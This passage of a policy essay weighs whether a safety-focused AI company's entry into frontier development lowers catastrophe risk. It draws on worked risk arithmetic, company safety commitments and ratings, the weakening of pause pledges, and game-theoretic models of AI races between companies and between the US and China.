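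Amodei claims more than Glover's scientist does, because he thinks Anthropic's presence makes things better. A closer parallel is Bernard Williams's 1973 example of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but can take a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a keener man who would push the research faster. Anyone who counts only consequences should tell George to accept. Williams objected that people are specially responsible for their own actions, and that George need not abandon his deepest commitments because of what someone else would do.

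If millions of lives were at stake, many people would think George's integrity mattered less than the outcome. But George helps only if he slows the work down, and if he turned out to be a brilliant chemist, the weapons would arrive sooner.

### A worked example

Suppose a careless company is on course to build superintelligence first, with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful company would run only a 5% risk, and if it entered the field, it would have a 40% chance of building superintelligence first. The overall risk would then be 60% of 20% plus 40% of 5%, which is 14%, six percentage points lower than if the careful company had stayed out.

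Now suppose that its entry also speeds up the field, leaving everyone less time for safety work, and adds six percentage points to both companies' risks. The overall risk is then 60% of 26% plus 40% of 11%, or 20%, which cancels the gain.

In general, the careful company's entry reduces the risk only if the speed-up adds less risk than the company's chance of winning multiplied by the difference between the two companies' risks. Here that is 40% of 15 points, or six points. If the careful company had only a 10% chance of winning, a speed-up that added 1.5 points would cancel the benefit.

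Entry might also change how carefully each company behaves:

| What happens | Risk if the careless company wins | Risk if the careful company wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | 20% | – | 20% |
| It enters | 20% | 5% | 14% |
| It enters and speeds up the field | 26% | 11% | 20% |
| It also gets its rival to adopt safer practices | 21% | 11% | 17% |
| It speeds up the field and lowers its own standards to keep up | 26% | 16% | 22% |

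Nobody can measure the 20% or the 5%, because nobody has built a superintelligence. The chance of winning is a little easier to judge. The leading US companies are so close together that a careful one has a real chance, though nobody can say whether it is 20% or 40%. Researchers can try to model how many weeks a company adds to or takes off the timetable, but they can't reliably model how much danger each week adds. The best evidence comes from whether rivals copy the careful company and whether it keeps to its own standards when they become expensive.

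The calculation compares entering only with staying out. Even if the true figure were 14%, Häggström would still ask who had agreed to it.

### Has Anthropic sped up the field?

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the commercial race began without Anthropic. This supports Amodei's premise that others will build AI anyway. But attempts to be the careful developer have also created two more competitors. OpenAI began in 2015 partly as a safer alternative to Google's DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

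According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and some argue that it has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. The timing of recent models doesn't settle whether they are right. Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026, and by July the US government had also asked OpenAI to restrict a new model while it assessed the model's abilities. Anthropic may have prompted OpenAI to move faster, or OpenAI may already have been close to building such a model. If OpenAI was already close, Anthropic had little effect on the pace of development, but it also had only a small lead.

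### What rivals have copied

Frontier safety policies are the clearest case of developers copying one another. By June 2026, less than three years after Anthropic published the first, five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and the French company Mistral had not published their own.

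Anthropic can't take all the credit for responsible scaling policies. Holden Karnofsky, who now works there, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he and METR developed and pitched the basic idea in 2023. Governments then persuaded 16 companies to promise to adopt such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and some laws now require them. Anthropic's early example probably helped, since officials could point to a policy that a leading company had already accepted.

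Embedded evaluators may be spreading too. Amodei says that Anthropic's evaluators have started work and that the White House accord advocated similar steps. The accord was signed soon after Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators, which fits a race to the top, but the administration had its own reasons to act after the summer's break-ins. And the accord requires only an outside auditor or evaluator, who may see much less than someone with an employee's access.

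Holding back a finished model is stronger evidence of care, because it can cost a company sales. Axios reported that Anthropic had not released Mythos when it revealed that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks for as little as $50 a run. Rushing to sell it could have given many criminals the means to carry out such attacks.

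The companies deserve less credit for later restrictions, because the US government was behind them. It told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners", according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect model weights and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them.

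Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did the checking themselves:

1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats.
2. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence.
3. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

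| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53%. They did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some companies also hardly develop models, so the promise to protect weights made little sense for them.

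Companies could also score higher because their promises were vague or because they didn't make certain products. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that produce either.

OpenAI met 25 indicators and Anthropic 24, so the company best known for caution did no better on this measure than its main rival. They were the only two companies to test for every kind of danger listed in the commitments, and the only two to give the government direct access to their models for risk assessments. Wang and colleagues couldn't show whether the commitments changed any company's behaviour, and they suspect that the first companies to sign were already closer to meeting them.

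### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute's ratings are more recent and cover more of what companies do about extreme risks. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Zhipu AI and Alibaba a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

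These grades support part of Amodei's case, since Anthropic led in five of the six areas. But no company got more than a D+ for its plans to keep control of very powerful AI. If the experts are right, the difference in risk between the careful company and its rivals may be much smaller than the difference between 5% and 20%. Evidence collection also ended on 3 June, before the companies disclosed that summer's break-ins.

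The grades show little sign of a race to the top. Of the eight companies that also appeared in the previous edition, in December 2025, only Meta improved. OpenAI, Zhipu AI, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and the other three stayed the same. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may account for part of the decline.

The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it isn't a neutral judge. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. That could lower every developer's grade, but it doesn't explain why some grades fell.

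Competition has also shortened testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that they found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can repeat known checks quickly, but they are less likely to find a danger that nobody has thought of.

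### How the safety policies changed

The July 2026 ratings also recorded a retreat. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. The main changes were these:

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety measures fell behind | February 2026: consider a pause only if competitors do the same |
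| OpenAI | December 2023: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | April 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols" if safeguards weren't ready | February 2025: its adoption of the rules "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
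| Meta | February 2025: "stop development" of a model whose critical risks it could not reduce | By mid-2026: pledge withdrawn |

Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the ratings, is the source for the descriptions of Anthropic's and Meta's later positions. She told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that both Google DeepMind and Meta had since "voided those commitments entirely". OpenAI attached conditions to its new clause, saying it would announce any change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

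Anthropic's change matters most here, because the case for a careful developer depends on it holding back when others would not. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, explains that under the old policy the company had to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of ability. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments had stopped making sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

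This is the argument that someone else would do it anyway, and it applies precisely when a careful developer's restraint would matter most. The 5% risk in the worked example depends on the careful company stopping if its tests went badly. If it would stop only when its rivals did, its risk in a close race would be more like theirs.

Anthropic had also eased a requirement in May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the security standard for the model, which no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to the systems handling the weights.

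The new policy has some merit. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds a public list of safety goals and regular risk reports with outside review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regrets the loss of hard commitments but thinks dropping them openly shows "higher integrity than silently breaking them later". Outsiders can use the reports to criticise the company, although the reports do not oblige anyone to stop.

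Conditional promises could work if the companies made them to one another. If each agreed to pause when the others did, one clear signal could lead them all to pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that the companies' calls for a joint pause in 2026 did not define any such signal.

OpenAI's experience suggests that pausing alone for a short time harms a developer less than the new policies imply. It stopped training after the Hugging Face break-in and still released Astra in September. But both this pause and the one in the autumn followed accidents, and neither lasted long enough to show how much a pause of several months would set a developer back.

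### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No accident had prompted the decision. The company wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Nolan reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders.

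Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Many things move a share price, so the rise doesn't prove that caution is profitable, but it is some evidence against the idea that shareholders will never tolerate caution.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run will probably slow dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods on smaller models, then use those improvements in the run that starts in January.

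Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research would do more if the company kept it up. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by only about four months, well short of the extra year or two he hopes for. These estimates all come from a single model of a process nobody has observed, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

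They also measure only time. Six weeks of security work could matter far more than a delay of two or three days if it stopped someone from stealing the weights. But if Anthropic's presence at the frontier has brought dangerous abilities forward by even a month, the delay offsets at most about a tenth of that. Anthropic would have to make up the rest by improving safety or by getting its rivals to slow down too.

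## What models of technology races predict

Whether Anthropic's rivals would also slow down depends partly on what each company gains by holding back and what it expects the others to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. A "game" lists the players, their options, and a score for how much each player values each outcome. The scores in the first example are invented, but most of the published models use the same comparisons.

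### Pacing or racing

Suppose AI carries no risk of catastrophe, and two developers, or two countries, must each choose whether to pace AI development or race. If both pace, each scores 4. If both race, each scores 3.5, because they spend heavily and neither gets ahead. If only one races, it takes the lead and scores 4.5, while the other falls behind and scores 1.5.

Each player then does better by racing, getting 4.5 instead of 4 if the other paces and 3.5 instead of 1.5 if the other races. So both race and get 3.5, although both would have got 4 by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace doesn't help, because each player would gain by breaking it.

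Now add a shared risk of catastrophe. If anyone races, the danger costs both players 1.5 points on average:

| Your choice | Your score if the other paces | Your score if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, no catastrophe risk | 4 | 1.5 |
| Race, no catastrophe risk | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Pace, shared catastrophe risk | 4 | 0 |
| Race, shared catastrophe risk | 3 | 2 |

With the risk included, a player who races while the other paces gets only 3, so neither wants to be the first to race. But a player who paces while the other races gets 0, so each still races if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can give up and catch a hare alone.

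If p is the chance that the other side paces, pacing scores 4p on average and racing scores 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means the other side must be at least two-thirds likely to pace.

Including the catastrophe changes the comparison between racing and pacing only if the other side paces, because then your racing creates the danger. If the other side is already racing, the danger exists whatever you do, so it takes 1.5 points off both of your options and racing still scores two points higher. The published models differ mainly in how much danger one player can add or remove by its own choice.

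*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three authors were at OpenAI, lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is high trust, which is p in the stag hunt. The other four correspond to the game's scores: a large shared gain if everyone cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that cheats, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. Moving any one of these scores one point in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the trust needed for pacing from two-thirds to a half.

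This gives governments and companies several ways to help besides building trust. Askell and colleagues note that drug companies also want to be first to market but don't usually race to the bottom on safety, and they suggest that liability and regulation are the main reason. Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. If latecomers can copy the leader cheaply, as they often can in other industries, companies have less reason to cut corners. They also warn that very rapid progress would make cooperation harder, because companies would have fewer chances to reward or punish one another.

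### Does a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that assumption and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. A rival afraid of losing its nuclear deterrent might attack first, and an AI able to defeat a superpower's army could destroy its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, a handful of people could use it to overthrow their own government. A state would benefit from winning only if it avoided all three dangers, so Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating as long as the other cooperates too.

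In their illustrative scores, a state gets 10 if both states cooperate, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it cooperates alone. A state should then cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think checks on an agreement need not be perfect.

In another example from the same paper, however, the United States chooses to build a superintelligence. It believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. This example leaves out war and tyranny, which Katzke and Futerman would count among the harms of racing. Their conclusion depends on those harms being so large that winning is hardly better than losing, and a leader who expects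 to win without them won't accept that.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. Two players are almost able to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the AGI is safe. If it is, the first to deploy gains 100 and the other player gains nothing. If it isn't, both players lose 200. The first to deploy also loses 10 in either case. That player can expect 60 − 80 − 10 = −30, and the other can expect −80, so each would rather be first despite the expected loss.

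If the harm from a catastrophe rises from 200 to 1,000, the scores become −350 and −400. Being first is still better by 50, because the catastrophe harms both players equally. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where waiting keeps the peace, so the prospect of a worse war gives each side more reason to wait.

Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%. If the loss from a catastrophe rises from 200 to 1,000, the player's gain from going first rises from 80 to 160. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and cites Amodei's argument for building at the frontier as an example.

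Tan's result depends on the assumption that if you wait, your rival will certainly deploy, and with the same chance of disaster. Models in which players choose before the race is under way tend to give more hopeful results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most detailed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute. In its model, each state chooses between a pause, which gives up speed for complete safety, and a race, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins.

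They measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states competing for a winner-takes-all prize, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give roughly these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of a safe win | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
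| More than 8.9 times | Each pauses even if the other races |

The prospect of a large enough catastrophe does deter these states from racing, because a state that pauses might still finish first. If it pauses while an equal rival races, it has about an 18% chance of finishing first, which lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. The threshold is high, at 8.9, because such a small reduction is worth the sacrifice only if the catastrophe would be extremely bad. In Tan's game, waiting doesn't lower the risk, so no threshold exists.

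In both models, one side's restraint has no effect on the other's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, p in the stag hunt depends partly on a player's own choice, and both sets of numbers understate the value of pacing.

### Racing to the Precipice

The games so far offer two choices, but a developer can also take more or fewer precautions. The model that most later work builds on is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works like this:

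1. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. There are n of them.
2. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
3. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
4. A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
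5. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
6. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice. They consider three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's.

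In the first condition, suppose a team lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the reduction only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses s = μ/(en).

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
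|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Only their own | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

Here Δ is the top team's lead in capability over the second. Safety can't go above 1, so the formulas change when μ is large. In the first row, the chance of disaster is zero once μ reaches en. In the second row, the chance becomes (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] once μ reaches en − e + 1. The last term in the third row applies only when μ is greater than e.

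With μ = 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, hostility 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, hostility 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In the first case, two teams that do not know their own capability both choose a safety level of 0.75. Each gains little by cutting a precaution, because it does not know whether that would decide the race. Once teams know their own capability, a weak one realises that it can win only by skimping on safety, and each team's safety level falls to half its capability. The more capable team has an average capability of 1, so the average risk is 50%.

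When every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as much precaution as its lead allows. If it is 0.1 ahead of a fully hostile rival, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, because at any higher level the rival could overtake it by dropping some or all precautions. A safety level of 0.1 means a 90% risk of disaster. A lead of 1 or more would allow complete safety, but close races are common enough to make the overall risk slightly higher than when teams know only their own capability.

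Halving the hostility between rivals greatly reduces the risk of disaster in all three conditions, because losing no longer seems as bad as a disaster. It also makes public information slightly safer than private information, so secrecy isn't always safer.

These results depend on the assumptions that precautions always slow a developer down and that the race ends when the first AI is built. But some safety work may speed a developer up, because customers will give more work to agents they can trust, and that would weaken the temptation to skimp on safety. In the model, a disaster is also never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Roussel and colleagues drop that restriction, which is largely why they find more room for restraint.

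### Knowing how close a rival is, and knowing whether it is cheating

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply similar reasoning to states developing a dangerous military technology. They find that a race is usually more dangerous the more a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. In their model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close have more reason to cut corners. Whether openness helps therefore depends heavily on how close the rivals are, and the leading American AI companies are very close.

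In these models, each side makes a single decision and can't respond to the other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible only once the more advanced firm's AI goes beyond what safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

Take one of their numerical examples. Safety research moves half as fast as a firm at full speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by 0.5. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of 1. The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster during a race compares with those two figures:

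- Below 0.5, the firms race, because faster growth is worth the danger to both of them.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both would rather pace, but neither will slow down for long against a rival that keeps racing. Either outcome can last, as in the stag hunt.
- Above 1, racing forever is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

Pacing can last in the middle range because each firm sees what the other does and can retaliate. A firm that cheats starts a race it would rather have avoided, so it has little to gain. But if a firm can hide a new model until release, it can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing then lasts only if the rival finds out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could help by revealing a firm's internal progress before it releases a model.

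This is compatible with "Racing to the Precipice", because the two models are about different kinds of information. A developer has a reason to cut precautions if it learns that a rival is just behind, and a reason to keep its promise to go slowly if it learns that the rival is keeping the same promise. An inspector who reported only whether each company was within an agreed limit might show companies whether their rivals were complying while revealing less about how close those rivals were.

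Information about a rival's conduct can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of danger, because both know in advance that once one stops there, the other has nothing to gain by continuing alone. But if news travels too slowly, a firm that stops may wait a long time for its rival to follow, and both may race until disaster is certain.

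Trust also matters, since each firm may suspect the other of being a fanatic who would never stop. With little trust, both firms always race to ruin. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to ruin, and with high trust they almost always stop. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm prefers to let the other stop first and then follow, but much faster detection removes this problem. The temptation to wait depends heavily on the assumption that stopping is permanent. A real developer can restart, as OpenAI has done twice this year, so it risks less by stopping first.

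### When rules help

In most of these models, rivals left to themselves take too much risk, but that doesn't mean every rule would help. *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, treats a race as a series of rounds. In each round, a team either takes precautions or skips them to move faster and risks a setback that wipes out its gains. Teams choose their strategies by copying teams that have done well, rather than by calculating which strategy is best.

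Whether safety rules help depends mostly on the length of the race. In a short race, the prize for finishing first outweighs everything else, so reckless teams tend to win at society's expense, and rules can help. In a long race, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions, and strict safety rules would then do harm. The finding about long races makes sense for ordinary products, where a setback means a failed product, but it is weaker advice about superintelligence because the model behind it doesn't include a setback that kills everyone.

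A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), explains that teams in the model share each round's earnings in proportion to their speed, but a team caught skipping precautions earns nothing because customers reject its product. If two teams share 10 points a round and precautions cost 1, two careful teams get 4 each. A reckless team that is 50% faster than a careful rival gets 6. If inspectors catch it a third of the time, its average falls to 4 and the advantage disappears, at least until the teams are close to the final prize.

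*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and building more capable models. Each wants to finish first and ignores the danger it creates for the other two. If they race, the companies in the model take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research into more capable models would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%.

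Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose that speed. The model therefore can't predict how fast a real race would be, but it is more useful for comparing policies. If one company alone adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way, and the world gets much less than the full benefit. Making all three spend a quarter of their computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, would still leave a 54% risk. Gan concludes that the White House accord, which relies on audits, would not slow the race.

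A speed limit would have to be strict, because progress depends on much more than the share of computing power a company devotes to it. Halving that share from 50% to 25% delays the end point by only about four months, from 18 months to about 22. The benefit of delay also depends on safety researchers learning at a steady rate while development slows. If they learn mainly by studying each new model, they would gain less from a slower pace.

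Gan finds that adding companies makes each one race harder. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about an industry with a fixed amount of money and talent. When more firms share these resources, they devote more of them to speed and less to safety. If the market is large enough, firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. Mergers could therefore make AI safer, but they would also concentrate power.

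Gan's model also suggests an alternative to mergers. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the safer pace. Gan admits that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would also read whatever was published.

### What the models leave out

Most of the models have two players. In the stag hunt, pacing makes sense if the other side is at least two-thirds likely to pace. With five companies, if any one could spoil the agreement and each is 90% likely to keep it, the chance that a company's four rivals all keep it is about 66%, just below the two-thirds needed. More players don't always increase the danger, though. In "Racing to the Precipice", if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the winner more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to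 skimp on safety.

The lead can also change hands. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a race game in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. Attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a formal model of competing countries in which a laggard that is fairly weak or only moderately hostile waits until it catches up before using a risky technology. A laggard that is both capable and very hostile is more likely to take the risk. A single-decision model can't represent catching up, because it fixes who is ahead before anyone chooses. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) instead treats the contest between the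 United States and China as a series of games.

Each country contains several players whose aims can differ. An American president might want an agreement with China while American companies race one another, and Roussel and colleagues point out that a government facing an election every four years may put winning ahead of what is best for the country. Antitrust law might also prevent companies from agreeing to slow down even if they all wanted to. Finding out what the companies and the Chinese government actually want requires evidence that no model can provide.

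Perhaps most importantly, most of the models leave out disagreement about the danger and give every player the same estimate of the risk. If one player in the first table believes in the shared catastrophe and the other doesn't, the doubter sees a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever the believer does. The believer sees a stag hunt but knows that the doubter will race, so it races too and scores 2 instead of 4. One doubter is enough to start a race that the other player thinks could end in disaster. To prevent it, the believer would have to convince the doubter or pay it to pace. The doubter gains only half a point by racing against someone who paces, so the believer could afford to pay, provided it could check that the doubter was pacing.

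## Is there a race, and what does calling it one do?

Models of technology races assume that there is a race. People who talk about an AI race may be claiming that companies or states are competing, that the competition has a finish line after which the winner keeps its advantage, or that "race" is a wise word to use. They often treat good evidence of competition as proof of the other two claims.

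### Who is competing, and for what

AI companies are clearly competing. Arbel and Tokson note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the leading developers change places in model rankings almost every month. American technology companies are spending more than $700 billion on data centres over 2025 and 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

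American officials say the second race exists. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, has said that the US "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip that Brookings replays in *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered AI into a range of military systems and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

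But the people using this language disagree about what winning means. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces several versions:

| Who | What would count as winning | What follows for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officials under Biden | Reaching AGI before China | Keep the best chips from China |
| David Sacks and Nvidia | Most of the world running on American technology | Sell chips widely, including to China |
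| The Chinese government, in its published plans | AI at work throughout the economy | Depend less on foreign suppliers |

Two of these goals lead to opposite policies, so an official who says only that America must win the race hasn't said whether to sell chips to China. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government set on reaching AGI first would be unlikely to do that.

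### What China wants

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, made the best-known case against the race story in his 2025 essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He wrote, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the story of a US–China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He argued that two countries are in a race only if both want to win it. He found that the strongest versions of the story came almost entirely from the West, often from people who stood to gain from it, and that the real race to AGI was between companies, mostly American ones.

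He and Kristy Loke set out the Chinese side in The Wire China in 2025. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, its top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy could rely less on cheap exports.

Chinese policy in 2026 mostly fits this account. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This is a weak commitment, but it appears in the country's main planning document. Transformer also reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, which a serious state AGI project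 would require.

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though their companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing combined, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are running other races, because of both government policy and the constraints on the industry. Transformer quotes Kyle Chan, who wrote the article, listing these races as efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical machines.

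Those constraints make the evidence harder to interpret. A company that cannot buy enough of the best chips will spend less on giant training runs whether or not it wants AGI. If American export controls explain much of the modest spending, Chinese aims could change quickly once chips became plentiful. Published plans might also leave out a secret programme, just as no published American plan of 1942 mentioned an atomic bomb. But a country would struggle to hide a project that needed hundreds of thousands of chips.

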